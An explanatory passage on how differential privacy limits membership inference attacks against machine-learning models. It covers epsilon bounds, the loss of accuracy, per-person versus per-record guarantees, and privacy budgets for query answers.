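A smaller ε gives stronger protection. If Bob starts with a 50 percent belief that Alice's record is in the training data, nothing he learns from the model can raise that probability above e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is 73 percent for ε = 1 and 99.97 percent for ε = 8. The limit holds however many queries he makes and whether the service returns labels or full probability vectors.

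Strong differential privacy can make a model much less useful. Truex and colleagues cite experiments on CIFAR-10 in which ε = 1 reduced an attack's accuracy to 50.8 percent and the model's training accuracy from 94.4 to 24.7 percent. At ε = 8, the attack's accuracy was 58.3 percent and the model's training accuracy was 68.6 percent. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* found that matching the accuracy of an unprotected model required an ε above 100, which makes the formal guarantee practically meaningless. The best compromise in its tests was to train a model on other data first, then train it on the private records with differential privacy.

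None of this prevents an attacker from finding confident inputs. A useful model has to learn that certain products or symptoms are typical of a class, and a search can find combinations of them. Shokri and colleagues note that a model that works well on new people necessarily reveals patterns that hold for the whole population, including people outside its training data. An attacker could therefore still build a shadow dataset from a differentially private model, but an attack trained on that dataset could reveal little about whether Alice's record was in the private model's training data.

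The protection is weaker when one person contributes several records. If a face-recognition model is trained on seven photographs of each person, a guarantee of ε = 1 per photograph becomes ε = 7 per person. One person's photographs could then change the probability of a given training result by a factor of up to e⁷, or about 1,100. A search for that person's face may therefore succeed even though the model reveals little about any single photograph.

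Truex and colleagues also mention applying differential privacy to the answers instead of the training. Each answer then uses up part of a fixed privacy budget. With a total ε of 8 and 0.01 per answer, simple addition allows 800 answers. That is enough for about five purchase records at 156 queries each, before counting the effect of the added noise. After that, the service has to stop answering or accept a weaker guarantee. The total has to cover all users who might cooperate, so one attacker with several accounts could use up the budget for everyone else.
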